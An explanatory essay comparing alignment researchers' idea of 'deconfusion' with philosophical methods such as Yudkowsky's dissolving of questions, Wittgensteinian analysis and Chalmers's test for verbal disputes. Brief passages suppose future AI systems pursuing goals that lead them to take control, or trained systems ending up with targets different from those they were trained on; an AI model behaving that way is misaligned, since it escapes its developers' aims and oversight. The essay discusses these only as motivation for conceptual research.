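# Deconfusion, Conceptual Analysis and Conceptual Engineering: How the Methods Compare

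## What do alignment researchers mean by deconfusion?

Deconfusion is research meant to let people think about a topic without continually and unknowingly saying incoherent things about it. The word comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, introduced it in 2018 to describe its own research. That research looked odd to outsiders because MIRI's staff believed advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity, yet they spent their time on mathematical logic and decision theory. Philosophers have worked on unclear concepts for far longer and have several methods for clarifying them. To compare these methods with deconfusion, we first need to know what alignment researchers mean by the term, and they do not entirely agree.

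### Alignment, agents and concepts

The word "alignment" is a good example of the confusion that deconfusion is supposed to clear up. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is being aligned and with what. They find that researchers answer in at least three ways. Some want a system's behaviour on measurable tasks to match its developers' intentions. Others look at systems in the social settings where people use them, and ask whether the systems worsen harmful trends such as inequality or misinformation. A third group worries about future systems more capable than humans, and wants to ensure that these systems do not pursue goals that lead them to take control.

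These aims can conflict. If a new technique stops a language model from making things up, people concerned with misinformation will count it as progress in alignment. People concerned with takeover may not, because the technique also makes the system more competent. MIRI belongs to the second group. Jha and colleagues note that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in that group around 2016.

Much of MIRI's work falls under agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, which aims to make advanced AI safe. One of its central topics is embedded agency. In textbook theories of rational choice, the reasoner is usually outside the world it reasons about, as a player sits outside a board game. A real reasoner is part of the world and smaller than it. It has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that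 work against one another. Researchers in agent foundations want to describe such reasoners mathematically.

In philosophy, a concept is what a person grasps when they understand a word, and it lets them tell which things the word applies to. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. For example, the extension of "prime number" is the set containing 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Different concepts can have the same extension. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to exactly the same animals, even though they differ in meaning. People can sort familiar things correctly without being able to say what those things have in common, but then they don't know how to sort unfamiliar ones.

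### Soares's definition

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described deconfusion in a research update that several MIRI staff helped write. He meant, roughly, making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. At ten, he wrote, his thoughts about it were rearranged confusion. He wondered how infinity plus 8 could equal infinity, and what would follow from subtracting infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he was no longer confused in this way, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700.

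Soares does not explain what changed. In the late nineteenth century, Cantor counted two sets as equal in size when their members can be paired one to one, with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. The enlarged set is therefore the same size as the original. In that sense "8 plus infinity is infinity" is true, and it leads to no contradiction.

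The trouble came from subtracting infinity from infinity. Removing every number above 8 from the counting numbers leaves eight numbers. Removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many, and removing all the counting numbers leaves none. Each case takes infinitely many things from infinitely many things, but the results differ, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value and infinity can't be subtracted from both sides of an equation. The child's second question has no numerical answer because it relied on an operation that does not exist. Cantor also proved that the counting numbers can't be paired one-to-one with all the points on a line, so infinite sets come in different sizes, and people had been using one word for all of them.

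In this story, Soares is most interested in the fact that the cure for the confusion could be passed on to other people. He was not as good a mathematician as Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700, but he could think coherently where they could not because somebody had written down better concepts. He sees the same pattern in physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena using intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and put the content into a few lines of mathematics that other people could build on.

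His other example, the dangers of AI, is less convincing. He says that in 1998 conversations about the subject went in circles, and that even people who are now serious thinkers about it said things that sound confused today, such as "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept", "but the economy's already superintelligent" and "we could just unplug it". By 2018, he says, a fourteen-year-old could skip all this by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But "we could just unplug it" is a clear claim about what people could do with a dangerous machine, and it is either true or false. There is a proof that the old way of talking about infinity leads to contradictions, whereas AI risk was the subject of a long argument that one side thinks it has won. People taking part in such an argument can find it hard to tell whether an opponent is confused or simply disagrees.

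The definition also explains how MIRI regarded its own results. The best known are logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice. Soares granted that working machine learning researchers had no use for either, and said the theories were not meant to be useful to them. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier he and his colleagues could not have written down any such theory. He also complained that no AI venue would take a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. He thought this was partly because the clarified version usually sounds obvious once stated.

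### Why "optimization" and "aiming" are still confused

MIRI most wanted to repair the concepts of optimization and of aiming an optimizer. Loosely, to optimize is to push some part of the world towards certain outcomes and away from others, and to aim an optimizer is to determine which outcomes it pushes towards. Soares expects AI systems smarter than people to optimize on an enormous scale, and he thinks that the more powerfully a system optimizes, the more precisely its makers have to aim it. He suspects that today's concepts of optimization and aiming don't allow that much precision, even when the researchers using them care a great deal about safety.

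Soares's evidence is partly introspective. He says that if he were asked to explain what he means by the two words, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. This is decent evidence about Soares but weaker evidence about everybody else. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone who works in agent foundations, makes a similar complaint about the often-repeated claim in its title. It argues that if "we" means everyone, the claim takes serious scholarship to support, because statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields have studied agents for decades.

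Soares next argues that people could build a powerful optimizer without coherent concepts of optimization and aiming. Evolution produced human brains without any model of the process. It selected genomes only for how well they spread, but the resulting brains pursue other things that correlated with spreading in the ancestral environment. This is why people eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control.

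Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to a system's internal numbers to improve its score on some measure. Soares fears that engineers could produce a very capable system this way and then find that its targets differ from the measure they trained it on. They would have built it without being able to explain what it means for a system to be aimed at anything.

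He then illustrates the confusion with a smaller question. Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not seem like systems that could take over the world, however much computing power they have. One reason is that they reason only about a board, and some of the difficulties of alignment seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But it is unclear what reasoning about the real world means. It cannot require that the possibilities a system considers include reality exactly as it is, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world with no idea that physical equations describe it. Perhaps it requires the system to build inner models that are, in some sense, small representations of the whole of reality. But that leaves unexplained why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as such a model when a chessboard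 does not.

Soares thinks the questions are probably confused themselves, and offers them to point towards a part of the alignment problem that he cannot yet name. He thinks naming a problem precisely is half of solving it. He also expects that people can clear up some confusions only after clearing up others.

### Shimi's account

The 2018 definition describes the condition that deconfusion is meant to bring about, and hardly says how anyone gets there. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, tried to fill the gap in June 2021. In Shimi's account, to deconfuse an idea is to dissolve the confusion about it by reducing it to ideas that people already understand better, always with some application in mind. ("Dissolve" echoes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who recommends explaining why a question seems to need an answer instead of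 answering it.)

Shimi uses "application" broadly, to include curiosity, the general advance of knowledge, or the needs of a particular proposal for aligning AI. Whatever the application, it gives people a reason to clear up a concept and a basis for choosing which version of a vague intuition to keep. Shimi says that the goal is not to find the concept's essence.

The account also needs a view of what confusion is. Lacking a mathematical model is not enough, since people get by without one for most of the ideas they use. Nor does Shimi include the state of a student who has yet to read a textbook that would answer every question. In that case somebody has already done the deconfusing, and what remains is study. Shimi lists six kinds of confusion that do qualify, with little in the way of cases, though cases are easy to supply:

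- Incoherence. People say one thing now and the opposite later, as competing intuitions take turns at winning. Someone accepts that infinity plus eight is no bigger than infinity, and an hour later insists that adding to a collection always makes it bigger.
- Too many threads. People have plenty of intuitions and no way to pull them together. "Intelligence" calls up chess, tact, a gift for languages and a crow bending a wire into a hook.
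- Motte-and-bailey with oneself. In an argument, the motte-and-bailey trick is to make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one under attack, and then carry on as if the bold one had survived. People can do this to themselves without noticing. Someone calls a chatbot "aligned" because it follows instructions, and later feels reassured, by the same word, that no descendant of it would ever seize power.
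- Underdeterminacy. The intuitions cover only a small part of the ground. With "reasoning about the real world", most people feel sure about the chess computer and about the hunter-gatherer, and have nothing to say about a program that trades shares.
- Disagreement without a crux. A crux is a point such that settling it would change somebody's mind. Two people can agree on everything that markets do and still dispute, with no end in sight, whether the economy is already superintelligent.
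- Inadequate language. The available words seem wrong for the subject, and one new word would not be enough to put it right. Soares was in this position when he could only gesture at a part of the alignment problem.

Shimi explains most of these by comparing deconfusion to writing a function, a piece of code that turns inputs into outputs, without yet knowing how to write it. In the case of too many threads, the programmer knows the right output for many inputs but can only list them as separate cases, so the code will fail on the first input that is not on the list. In the case of an underdetermined function, the programmer knows the right output for very few inputs. When two programmers disagree without a crux, neither can point to an input on which their versions should differ.

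Shimi calls the end product of deconfusion a handle, an account of the confusing concept in clearer terms that people can then use. The best handle is a formal definition that leaves open exactly as much as it should. Shimi warns that anyone with a little practice can produce a formal definition of anything. The hard part is arguing that the definition captures the concept, and that the same argument would not support another definition equally well.

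Less complete handles are also useful. A definition can help even if parts of it are still open, or if it only rests on simpler ideas that people find less confusing. A working computer model can help too, though people can run a program without understanding it. So can a list of representative examples, which gives part of the concept's extension and leaves the rest to the reader. Shimi even counts stories, since a story about how an AI system goes wrong fixes at least some details of what "going wrong" might involve.

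Sometimes the clearer terms are missing as well. If that happens once or twice, the researcher makes a few smaller handles and carries on. If it keeps happening, the subject needs a new language, which for Shimi is a set of basic notions for describing many things. The examples are Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, two mathematical frameworks from MIRI, and a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which divided the alignment problem in a new way. The paper separates whether engineers have chosen the right measure to train a system on from whether the trained system ends up pursuing that measure, and so provides a vocabulary for Soares's worry about evolution. As a rule of thumb, Shimi treats a result as a handle if it is ready for use in the application, and as a language if people must first use it to clear up something else. By that test, Cantor's pairing rule is a handle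 on "same size", and set theory is the language around it.

Translation links a confusing subject to one that people understand better, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a new language. The link can be anything from a loose analogy to an exact mathematical equivalence. Shimi had no example from alignment. A familiar one from mathematics is the use of coordinates to turn questions about curves into questions about equations. Similarly, a programmer might discover that the function they were struggling to write is already in a library under another name.

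Shimi distinguishes deconfusion from proposing a solution to the alignment problem, although work on a solution may begin with some deconfusion and may reveal new confusions. Shimi also excludes most ordinary science, because its concepts are already in order. Shimi considered calling deconfusion "conceptual engineering", a term from philosophy, but decided against it. Shimi did not present the account as a finished definition and, after a conversation with Soares, concluded that it was not yet a deconfusion of "deconfusion", because it had not made deconfusion any easier to do.

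### Does deconfusion need an application?

Soares's definition does not mention application, and some early readers of Shimi's essay objected to his adding it. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that deconfusion makes fuzzy, intuitive and perhaps ill-defined ideas concrete and well specified, and that this does not require a use for the result. The commenter also thought that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had started because they noticed that people talked in conflicting ways whenever a certain phrase came up, and wanted to find out what was wrong, not because they had a use in mind.

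The commenter also said that a fully deconfused concept will have a natural formal definition, and that once someone writes it down, people will recognize the essence of the original concept in it. Even if the definition has no practical use, trying to write it tests whether the concept is understood, much as trying to write a program shows programmers whether they understand the task. This would explain why so much deconfusion research produces mathematics that looks premature or unnecessary.

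Shimi agreed with almost all of this, and accepted that anyone who has totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program, but argued that people often don't need to go that far. For some purposes a partial clarification is enough to keep people from talking nonsense, and partial clarifications may be most of what a young field has.

Shimi and the commenter disagree less than it first appears. If curiosity counts as an application, then so does wanting to talk sense, and Shimi's requirement rules nothing out, as the commenter also noticed. But they do differ over when to stop, and there is a further difference that neither pursued. If the purpose decides which version of an intuition to keep, then two people with different purposes could start from the same word, end with different definitions, and both succeed. If instead a successful definition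 contains the essence of the original concept, one of them has presumably missed it. Soares sounds more like the commenter here, because he hopes for concepts that "cleave nature at its joints", and any such joints would be the same whatever a person's purposes. Philosophers have long argued over the same point, with some wanting to say what an existing concept amounts to and others wanting to build a better one for the job.

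### After MIRI

MIRI later moved away from the programme. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push of the previous few years had largely failed, and in 2023 the institute began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its Agent Foundations team left to work independently at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that this was because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time.

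The word "deconfusion" has stayed in use since the programme ended. LessWrong's tag page *Deconfusion*, last edited in May 2026, gives it a narrow sense, the branch of alignment research that MIRI described in 2018, and a broad sense that applies to any subject. The posts under the tag include one from July 2025 on deconfusing "AI" and "evolution". Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, still uses the narrow sense. Its *Our research agenda* describes the group's broad direction as helping to "deconfuse researchers about AI" and to form a paradigm for the field. The idea of a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for whom it includes the concepts, theories and methods that researchers in a field share. According to Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, agent foundations has no paradigm, which is why the group states many of its research problems as requests for deconfusion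 or for definitions.

Dovetail's wiki page *Deconfusion* describes what the work is like for researchers, who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but have not yet managed to define them. The page contrasts this work with research towards practical application. That contrast fits poorly with Shimi's account, although Shimi could reply that a safer application later on is still an application.

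Other people pursue much the same thing under other names. In 2026 a group called AFFINE held a month-long seminar on the foundations of alignment for about thirty people. *AFFINE a retrospective* says that current concepts of mind, life and values are inadequate, and that nobody has yet stated the core problems satisfactorily. The organisers asked participants to hold the whole problem in mind and not to aim for results within the month. They admit that they cannot measure whether this worked. They think such work is more urgent than before because AI systems are becoming very good at well-specified problems with clear tests of success, so progress may come to depend on people who can find the right problem to specify.

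University researchers have related complaints. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether agency is a good way of thinking about AI in the abstract and, if so, what the word means. *Rigor in AI* (2025) argues for conceptual clarity in AI research at large. Its example is "hallucination", which researchers have used for output that is nonsensical, is factually wrong, or goes beyond the input or the training data, and for mixtures of these. Anyone measuring how often a model hallucinates must first decide which of these to count. This problem is more modest than understanding the nature of optimization, and a list of definitions might well solve it, but it fits Soares's description of people talking at cross purposes without noticing.

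Doubts also come from within agent foundations. *We are confused about agency* argues, with about 65 per cent confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word for the state of knowledge about agents. The word suggests that people lack even the right concepts, whereas agency may be like biological life, intricate and varied, with some general principles but no single theory to discover. In the comments below the essay, one critic replied that physicists before Einstein could have said the same of space and time, and another that a biologist in 1900 was also missing fundamental concepts, despite all the biology already known. Both replies show that a field can be confused without knowing it, but they don't show that agent foundations is confused.

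The essay advises dropping the general claim and naming particular confusions that bear on safety, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. Its author adds in the discussion that someone who wants a safe AI system needs "deconfusion about a specific agent", the one they are going to build, and does not need to understand every possible agent.

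## How does dissolving a question differ from answering it?

Alignment researchers who speak of dissolving a confusion are drawing on essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, ten years before Soares introduced the word "deconfusion". In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky complains that philosophers try to answer questions such as "Do we have free will?" Some weigh the arguments on each side. More careful ones suspect that people mean different things by "free will", so they define the term and ask again. Others argue that the notion contradicts itself, or that it is meaningless because nothing observable depends on it.

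Yudkowsky thinks all of them stop too early, even those who are right. Even after someone has proved that people don't have free will, we still need to explain why they believe they do. Dissolving the question means describing the mental process that makes people feel there is a question, in enough detail that the feeling goes away.

### Why people argue about the falling tree

Yudkowsky's model case is the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. He once saw two people start to argue about this, one saying that it makes a sound like any other falling tree and the other asking how there could be a sound that no one hears. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, he accepts the usual diagnosis that one person uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's brain, while both agree that the tree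 produces only the vibrations. But he also wants to know what sort of mind would get into such an argument. He relies on a principle from psychological research on biases, that mistakes often reveal more about how people think than correct answers do.

His explanation starts with an imaginary factory where workers sort objects from a conveyor belt. Blue, egg-shaped "bleggs" are furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Red, cube-shaped "rubes" are smooth, do not glow and contain palladium. About 2 per cent of the blue eggs contain palladium, although they glow like the rest. Whether to call one of these a blegg depends on what the worker wants to know. The worker should treat it as a rube when choosing a bin, but as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow. Once the worker has checked its colour, shape, texture, glow and contents, there is nothing left to predict, yet the worker may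 still want to ask whether it is *really* a blegg.

In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky compares two simple neural networks that could do the sorting. Each is a set of units that pass activation to one another along connections. Network 1 has one unit for each of the five features and connects every unit to every other, which takes ten connections. When the network is given a furry, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, activation passes between the units until the network settles on predicting that the object glows and contains vanadium. No unit stands for "blegg". This design can be slow to settle, and it can count evidence twice when glowing supports vanadium and vanadium then supports glowing. The number of connections also grows quickly as features are added, reaching 4,950 for a hundred features.

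Network 2 adds a central unit and connects each feature only to that unit. Activation flows from the observed features through the centre to the unobserved ones in a single step, and a hundred features need only a hundred connections. Once a worker has observed all five features, every unit in Network 1 has a fixed value, but the central unit in Network 2 can still vary.

Naive Bayes, a statistical method that Yudkowsky recommends to his readers, has the same structure and shows how this can happen. It starts with the odds that an object is a blegg, then multiplies them, for each feature, by how common that feature is among bleggs relative to rubes. Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and being blue, egg-shaped, furry or glowing is nine times as common among bleggs, while the opposite of each is nine times as common among rubes. Suppose also that vanadium is 81 times as common in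 bleggs, and palladium is 81 times as common in rubes. For a blue, furry egg that does not glow and contains palladium, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/9 × 1/81 = 1. Even with all five features known, the method gives a fifty per cent chance that the object is a blegg.

Yudkowsky suggests that human brains are more like Network 2, because that design is fast and takes little computation, and that an unsettled central unit feels like an unanswered question. People cannot observe their own neural circuits by introspection, so the question seems to be about the tree. Vibrations and hearing normally occur together, but in the deserted forest the tree causes vibrations that no one hears. Similarly, people who agreed on Pluto's orbit, shape and mass still argued about whether it was a planet.

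Yudkowsky insists on an explanation of how a brain produces the confusion. The guess that people evolved to argue about words because those who gave up an argument lost status would not provide one, even if true, because it would only suggest why evolution favoured the confusion. A finished dissolution breaks the confusion into smaller pieces that are not themselves confusing. Yudkowsky expects it to leave no dissatisfaction, though people can feel finished when they are not.

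By this standard, the explanation is weakest in its claim about the brain. Yudkowsky wrote that neither network is biologically realistic, and he was only guessing that the brain resembles Network 2. Years later, a commenter on *Neural Categories* thought it more likely that the cortex resembles a sparsely connected Network 1. Another replied that brains use both designs. Someone who sees a sliver of a label and guesses what the far side of the can looks like probably first recognises it as a Coke can, which is what a central unit would do.

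A different commenter pointed out that features usually go together for a reason. If one geological process produces bleggs and another produces rubes, then "Is it really a blegg?" can mean "Which process made it?", and that question has a true answer. Yudkowsky could add a unit for the object's origin, and the central unit might still be unsettled after the worker learned the origin. In that case, the worker would have the same feeling before and after learning it, so nobody could tell from the feeling alone whether there was something left to find out.

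### Yudkowsky's account of free will

As homework, Yudkowsky asked readers for a "stack trace" of the free will debate. In programming, a stack trace is a record of the parts of a program that were running when an error occurred. Readers were not supposed to argue about whether people have free will, or whether it is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

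He published his own solution that June, beginning in *Possibility and Could-ness* with a simple planning program. The program takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It can do this by building up a collection of reachable states. When planning a car trip from San Jose, for example, it adds San Francisco if a road leads there, then Berkeley if another road connects it to San Francisco. The program does not drive anywhere while it searches. It has to treat the basic actions as available from the beginning, or it would have nothing to search through.

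Yudkowsky thinks human brains plan in a similar way by instinct, and that the label "reachable" feels from the inside like "I could do that". Brains also rule options out, sometimes in bulk. Someone trying to cover a board with dominoes can colour its squares in two alternating colours and notice that each domino covers one square of each. If the board has more squares of one colour than the other, they can rule out every arrangement without trying any. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action but one belongs with the options they have ruled out. But those actions still feel available, so determinism seems to contradict their freedom.

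A planner needs to consider several options even if physics allows only one outcome. It has to work out that action A would lead to X and action B to Y, compare X with Y, and output the action with the better result. Until it finishes, it cannot tell which action that will be. Yudkowsky therefore reads "I could jump off the cliff" as "I would go over the edge if I chose to". This is true even of someone whose brain makes it physically impossible for them to choose to jump.

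*Thou Art Physics* addresses the worry that if physics determines the whole future, nothing is left for a person to determine. People with this worry picture "me" and "physics" as separate, competing causes. Yudkowsky replies that a person is part of physics, as fingers are part of a hand, and that physics determines the future partly through people's deliberation. He also argues for "Requiredism", the position that choice and control *require* some determinism, because nobody could carry out a plan if their actions did not depend lawfully on their thoughts.

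People still feel that being free requires being the ultimate source of their decisions. In *The Ultimate Source*, someone runs into a burning orphanage and saves a toddler. Looking back, they notice that sympathy for the child did not force them to go in, since they would have stayed out if they had needed to prevent a nuclear war in the building next door. No other single motive forced them either, so they conclude that some further self made the choice. Yudkowsky answers that a person's motives and the way they combine can settle a decision that no single motive would.

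Events have many causes, so the rescuer's upbringing and deliberation can both be causes of the decision. The rescuer may also overlook this and think that if their upbringing caused the decision, they did not. To be the sole source of a decision, a person would have to create their own character without already having one, and Yudkowsky doesn't see how anyone could do that, even with a time machine.

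He then says what the feeling of freedom does indicate. He has it when he believes he could carry out any of several actions without interference, does not yet know which he will take, and is judging their consequences by his own emotions and morals. He is happy to say that people have free will in this sense, so he answers the question after all. His answer is close to the classical form of *compatibilism*, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. One commenter, who leaned towards denying free will, objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have this kind of control.

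The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky describes how several intuitions might arise but also decides to use the words "free will" for the situation in which one of them usually occurs. Someone who cares about free will because they want to know whether criminals deserve to suffer could accept the whole description and still reject this use of the words.

The description is plausible, but nobody in this discussion tested it on people. It was also not entirely new. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the AI pioneer John McCarthy had already traced the sensation of freedom to a deterministic mechanism that lists several choices, in a step open to introspection, before it picks one. A group of readers who tried the homework, in *Solution to the free will homework problem*, wrote an algorithm that answers questions like "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast?", but they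 were much less sure that humans work that way. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* offers a rival explanation, in which "could" reflects the lack of any general method for predicting what a decision algorithm will choose without running it. The two explanations differ on the cliff example, because most people are sure they will not jump but still say that they could.

Yudkowsky uses mental search to explain why people argue about free will, but search can also be part of an answer to what free will is. In *Neurocognitive free will* (2019), the psychologist Thomas Hills lists deliberation by searching among mental representations as one of the capacities he takes to be the basis of free will.

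Yudkowsky's account explains why people talk about what they could have done, but MIRI's researchers still had to find out how a machine should reason about such alternatives. His planner works out what would follow if it chose A, even though it will choose B. A MIRI paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examines what this "would" means for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Anyone who knows the program's code may be able to prove that it chooses B. Supposing that it chooses A then creates a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so "A would lead to X" is no better supported than "A would lead to disaster".

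### Wittgenstein, Hacker and the uses of language

Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed to make philosophical questions disappear long before Yudkowsky did. In his work after 1933, he treated them as confusions that arise from language, and thought that philosophers should clear them up by describing how people use the troublesome words, not by putting forward theories or reforming the language. Peter Hacker defends most of this view in *Some Remarks on Philosophy and on Wittgenstein's Conception of Philosophy* (2015). He compares language to a fishing net that people use skilfully but find hard to describe, and says that philosophers mistake tangles in the net for a new kind of fish.

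In this tradition, a philosopher would remind the two people in the forest that they already talk about an alarm ringing in an empty house, and also about a sound that exists only in someone's head. By comparing the two uses, they can see that each of them has been following a different rule for "sound", and they can stop arguing without anyone needing to mention neurons.

Hacker holds that no empirical discovery can solve or dissolve a philosophical problem, any more than a discovery in physics can solve a problem in mathematics. He thinks philosophers never need to wait for the results of an experiment, because competent speakers already know everything relevant and have only failed to put it together. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that a philosopher who cannot say how the brain produces the confusion has not finished.

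Hacker has the stronger argument about the falling tree. Yudkowsky accepted the diagnosis that the two people mean different things by "sound" before he drew either network, and he had no experiment to report. If neuroscientists found that brains look nothing like Network 2, his explanation of the argument would be wrong, but the argument would still be a confusion about a word. The networks instead help explain why people feel that something is missing after they have accepted the diagnosis. Hacker attributes confusion to similarities of grammatical form that hide differences in use, but this does not explain why the feeling persists in someone who has seen the difference.

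Hacker's method looks weaker where he draws conclusions about the mind. He argues that believing is not a mental state, because mental states such as anxiety lapse during sleep and can be interrupted, whereas people go on believing things while asleep and believing can't be interrupted. He infers that a belief can't be a brain state, since it is not a state at all. These are good observations about English, but it is less clear that they bear on what goes on in someone's head when they believe something, because people settled how to use the word "belief" without knowing anything about brains.

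Hacker's view also excludes Soares's main example of deconfusion from philosophy. Cantor gave people a new way to compare the sizes of sets, rather than describing how they already used the word "infinite". Hacker regards forming new concepts as work for mathematicians, and says that philosophers should clarify the concepts people already have.

### Taking the disputed word away

*Taboo Your Words*, which Yudkowsky published a few weeks before his essay on dissolving questions, gives a simpler technique. It is named after a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it. Yudkowsky advises people who are confused about a philosophical question to stop using the problematic word and its synonyms, and to describe what they expect to observe and the mechanisms they have in mind. Someone who has replaced "sound" with "acoustic vibrations" can replace that phrase too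 if it causes trouble, eventually with the wave equation. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares the technique to what philosophers call "unpacking" a term.

The technique can uncover disagreements as well as remove them. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. But if they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computer" or "think", they might find that they expected very different things.

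David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, works out a similar method in more detail. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, they stop using the word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something else, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. Chalmers allows one exception, which is a real disagreement that can't be expressed without the word, as might happen if two people gave up "good" in a language with no other moral word. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only the most basic concepts.

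Suppose Albert says people have free will and Barry says they do not. Yudkowsky would have them stop using the words "free will", "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible". Albert might then say that people imagine several futures, compare them, and move their bodies to bring about the one they like best. Barry might say that the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of physics, already fixed which one they would like best. Neither has to deny what the other says. Yudkowsky would then ask what happens in their heads to make the two statements seem to conflict.

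Chalmers would first replace only the term "free will" with two new ones. Freedom₁ is the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Albert and Barry may agree that people have freedom₁ and lack freedom₂. Chalmers would then ask whether they still disagree about anything else, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they do, they can repeat the procedure with "moral responsibility". If they find that they agree about how much responsibility people have, including whether anyone deserves punishment for its own sake, and differ only over how much of it the words "free will" imply, their dispute was verbal. Another pair using the same words may have a real dispute, so Chalmers does not think anyone can call the question of free will verbal in general.

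Suppose Albert thinks that a court should make a murderer suffer even if this deters and protects nobody, and Barry thinks it should not. They still disagree when they state their views without any of the words on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky's technique therefore allows the moral question, but his instruction to describe observations and mechanisms makes that question easy to miss. Chalmers looks for it directly, because he asks what people want a concept *for*, which can include deciding whom to punish.

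Chalmers also discusses people who agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂ but still insist that they disagree about which one is really freedom. He replies that they can study how their community uses the word if they care about language, but that nothing else important depends on the answer. The two methods work well together here, since Chalmers can show that the question is empty, and Yudkowsky's central unit would explain why it still feels like a real question and people keep asking it.

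### Does explaining an intuition discredit it?

Every belief, including every true one, has some psychological explanation. A neuroscientist could trace each step by which light from a cup leads someone to believe that there is a cup on the table. This would give nobody a reason to doubt the belief, and if anything it would show why people are good at detecting cups.

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to undermine it. Guy Kahane has pointed out that such arguments need two premises: that the belief has a certain cause, and that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it does not respond to whether the belief is true. The best-known example is Sharon Street's argument about ethics. Street holds that evolution shaped people's moral attitudes by favouring those that helped their ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led people to any moral truths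 that did not depend on anyone's attitudes. Her opponents mostly attack the premise that the cause is off-track. Evolution also shaped people's ability to count, and few conclude from this that arithmetic is unreliable.

Yudkowsky's treatment of the falling tree fits this pattern. His networks supply the first premise, a cause for the feeling that a question remains. The ordinary diagnosis supplies the second by showing that nothing is left to know once people have settled the facts about the vibrations and the experiences. Without that diagnosis, the networks would not discredit the feeling, because a central unit can also be unsettled when there is something left to discover.

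Free will is different, because the feeling that several actions are available is mostly accurate. If someone feels that they could pick up a banana, they usually would pick it up if they tried. Yudkowsky does not call the feeling an illusion, and when a commenter suggested that deliberation might be one, he answered that "explaining is not the same as explaining away". He rejects only the conclusion people draw from the feeling, that nothing in the past determines what they will do.

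His explanation does weaken one argument for that conclusion. By Bayes' rule, feeling free changes the odds of determinism only if the feeling is more likely in one case than the other. If people who plan would feel free whether or not determinism is true, the feeling is no evidence for or against it. A commenter on *Thou Art Physics* noticed that Yudkowsky had not ruled out that people feel free because their brains really are indeterministic.

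Some questions seem likely to remain even after we explain the intuitions behind them and clarify their terms. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, thinks that philosophers spend a great deal of effort on unimportant disputes, even though they constantly argue about whether their disputes are merely verbal. For much of the twentieth century, the leading schools of analytic philosophy were deeply suspicious of traditional philosophical questions, and this changed only in the 1980s. Bensinger shares some of that suspicion but thinks the change was right because the arguments for dismissing metaphysics were bad.

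He also believes that some of the remaining disputes have correct answers, and that most specialists in rational choice get Newcomb's problem wrong. In this problem, a person can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. People who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed one contains. The two sides can agree on all of this and stop using the word "rational", and still disagree about what to do. Fully explaining how the brain produces both intuitions would not settle how many boxes to take.

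## What is wrong with conceptual analysis, and does deconfusion avoid it?

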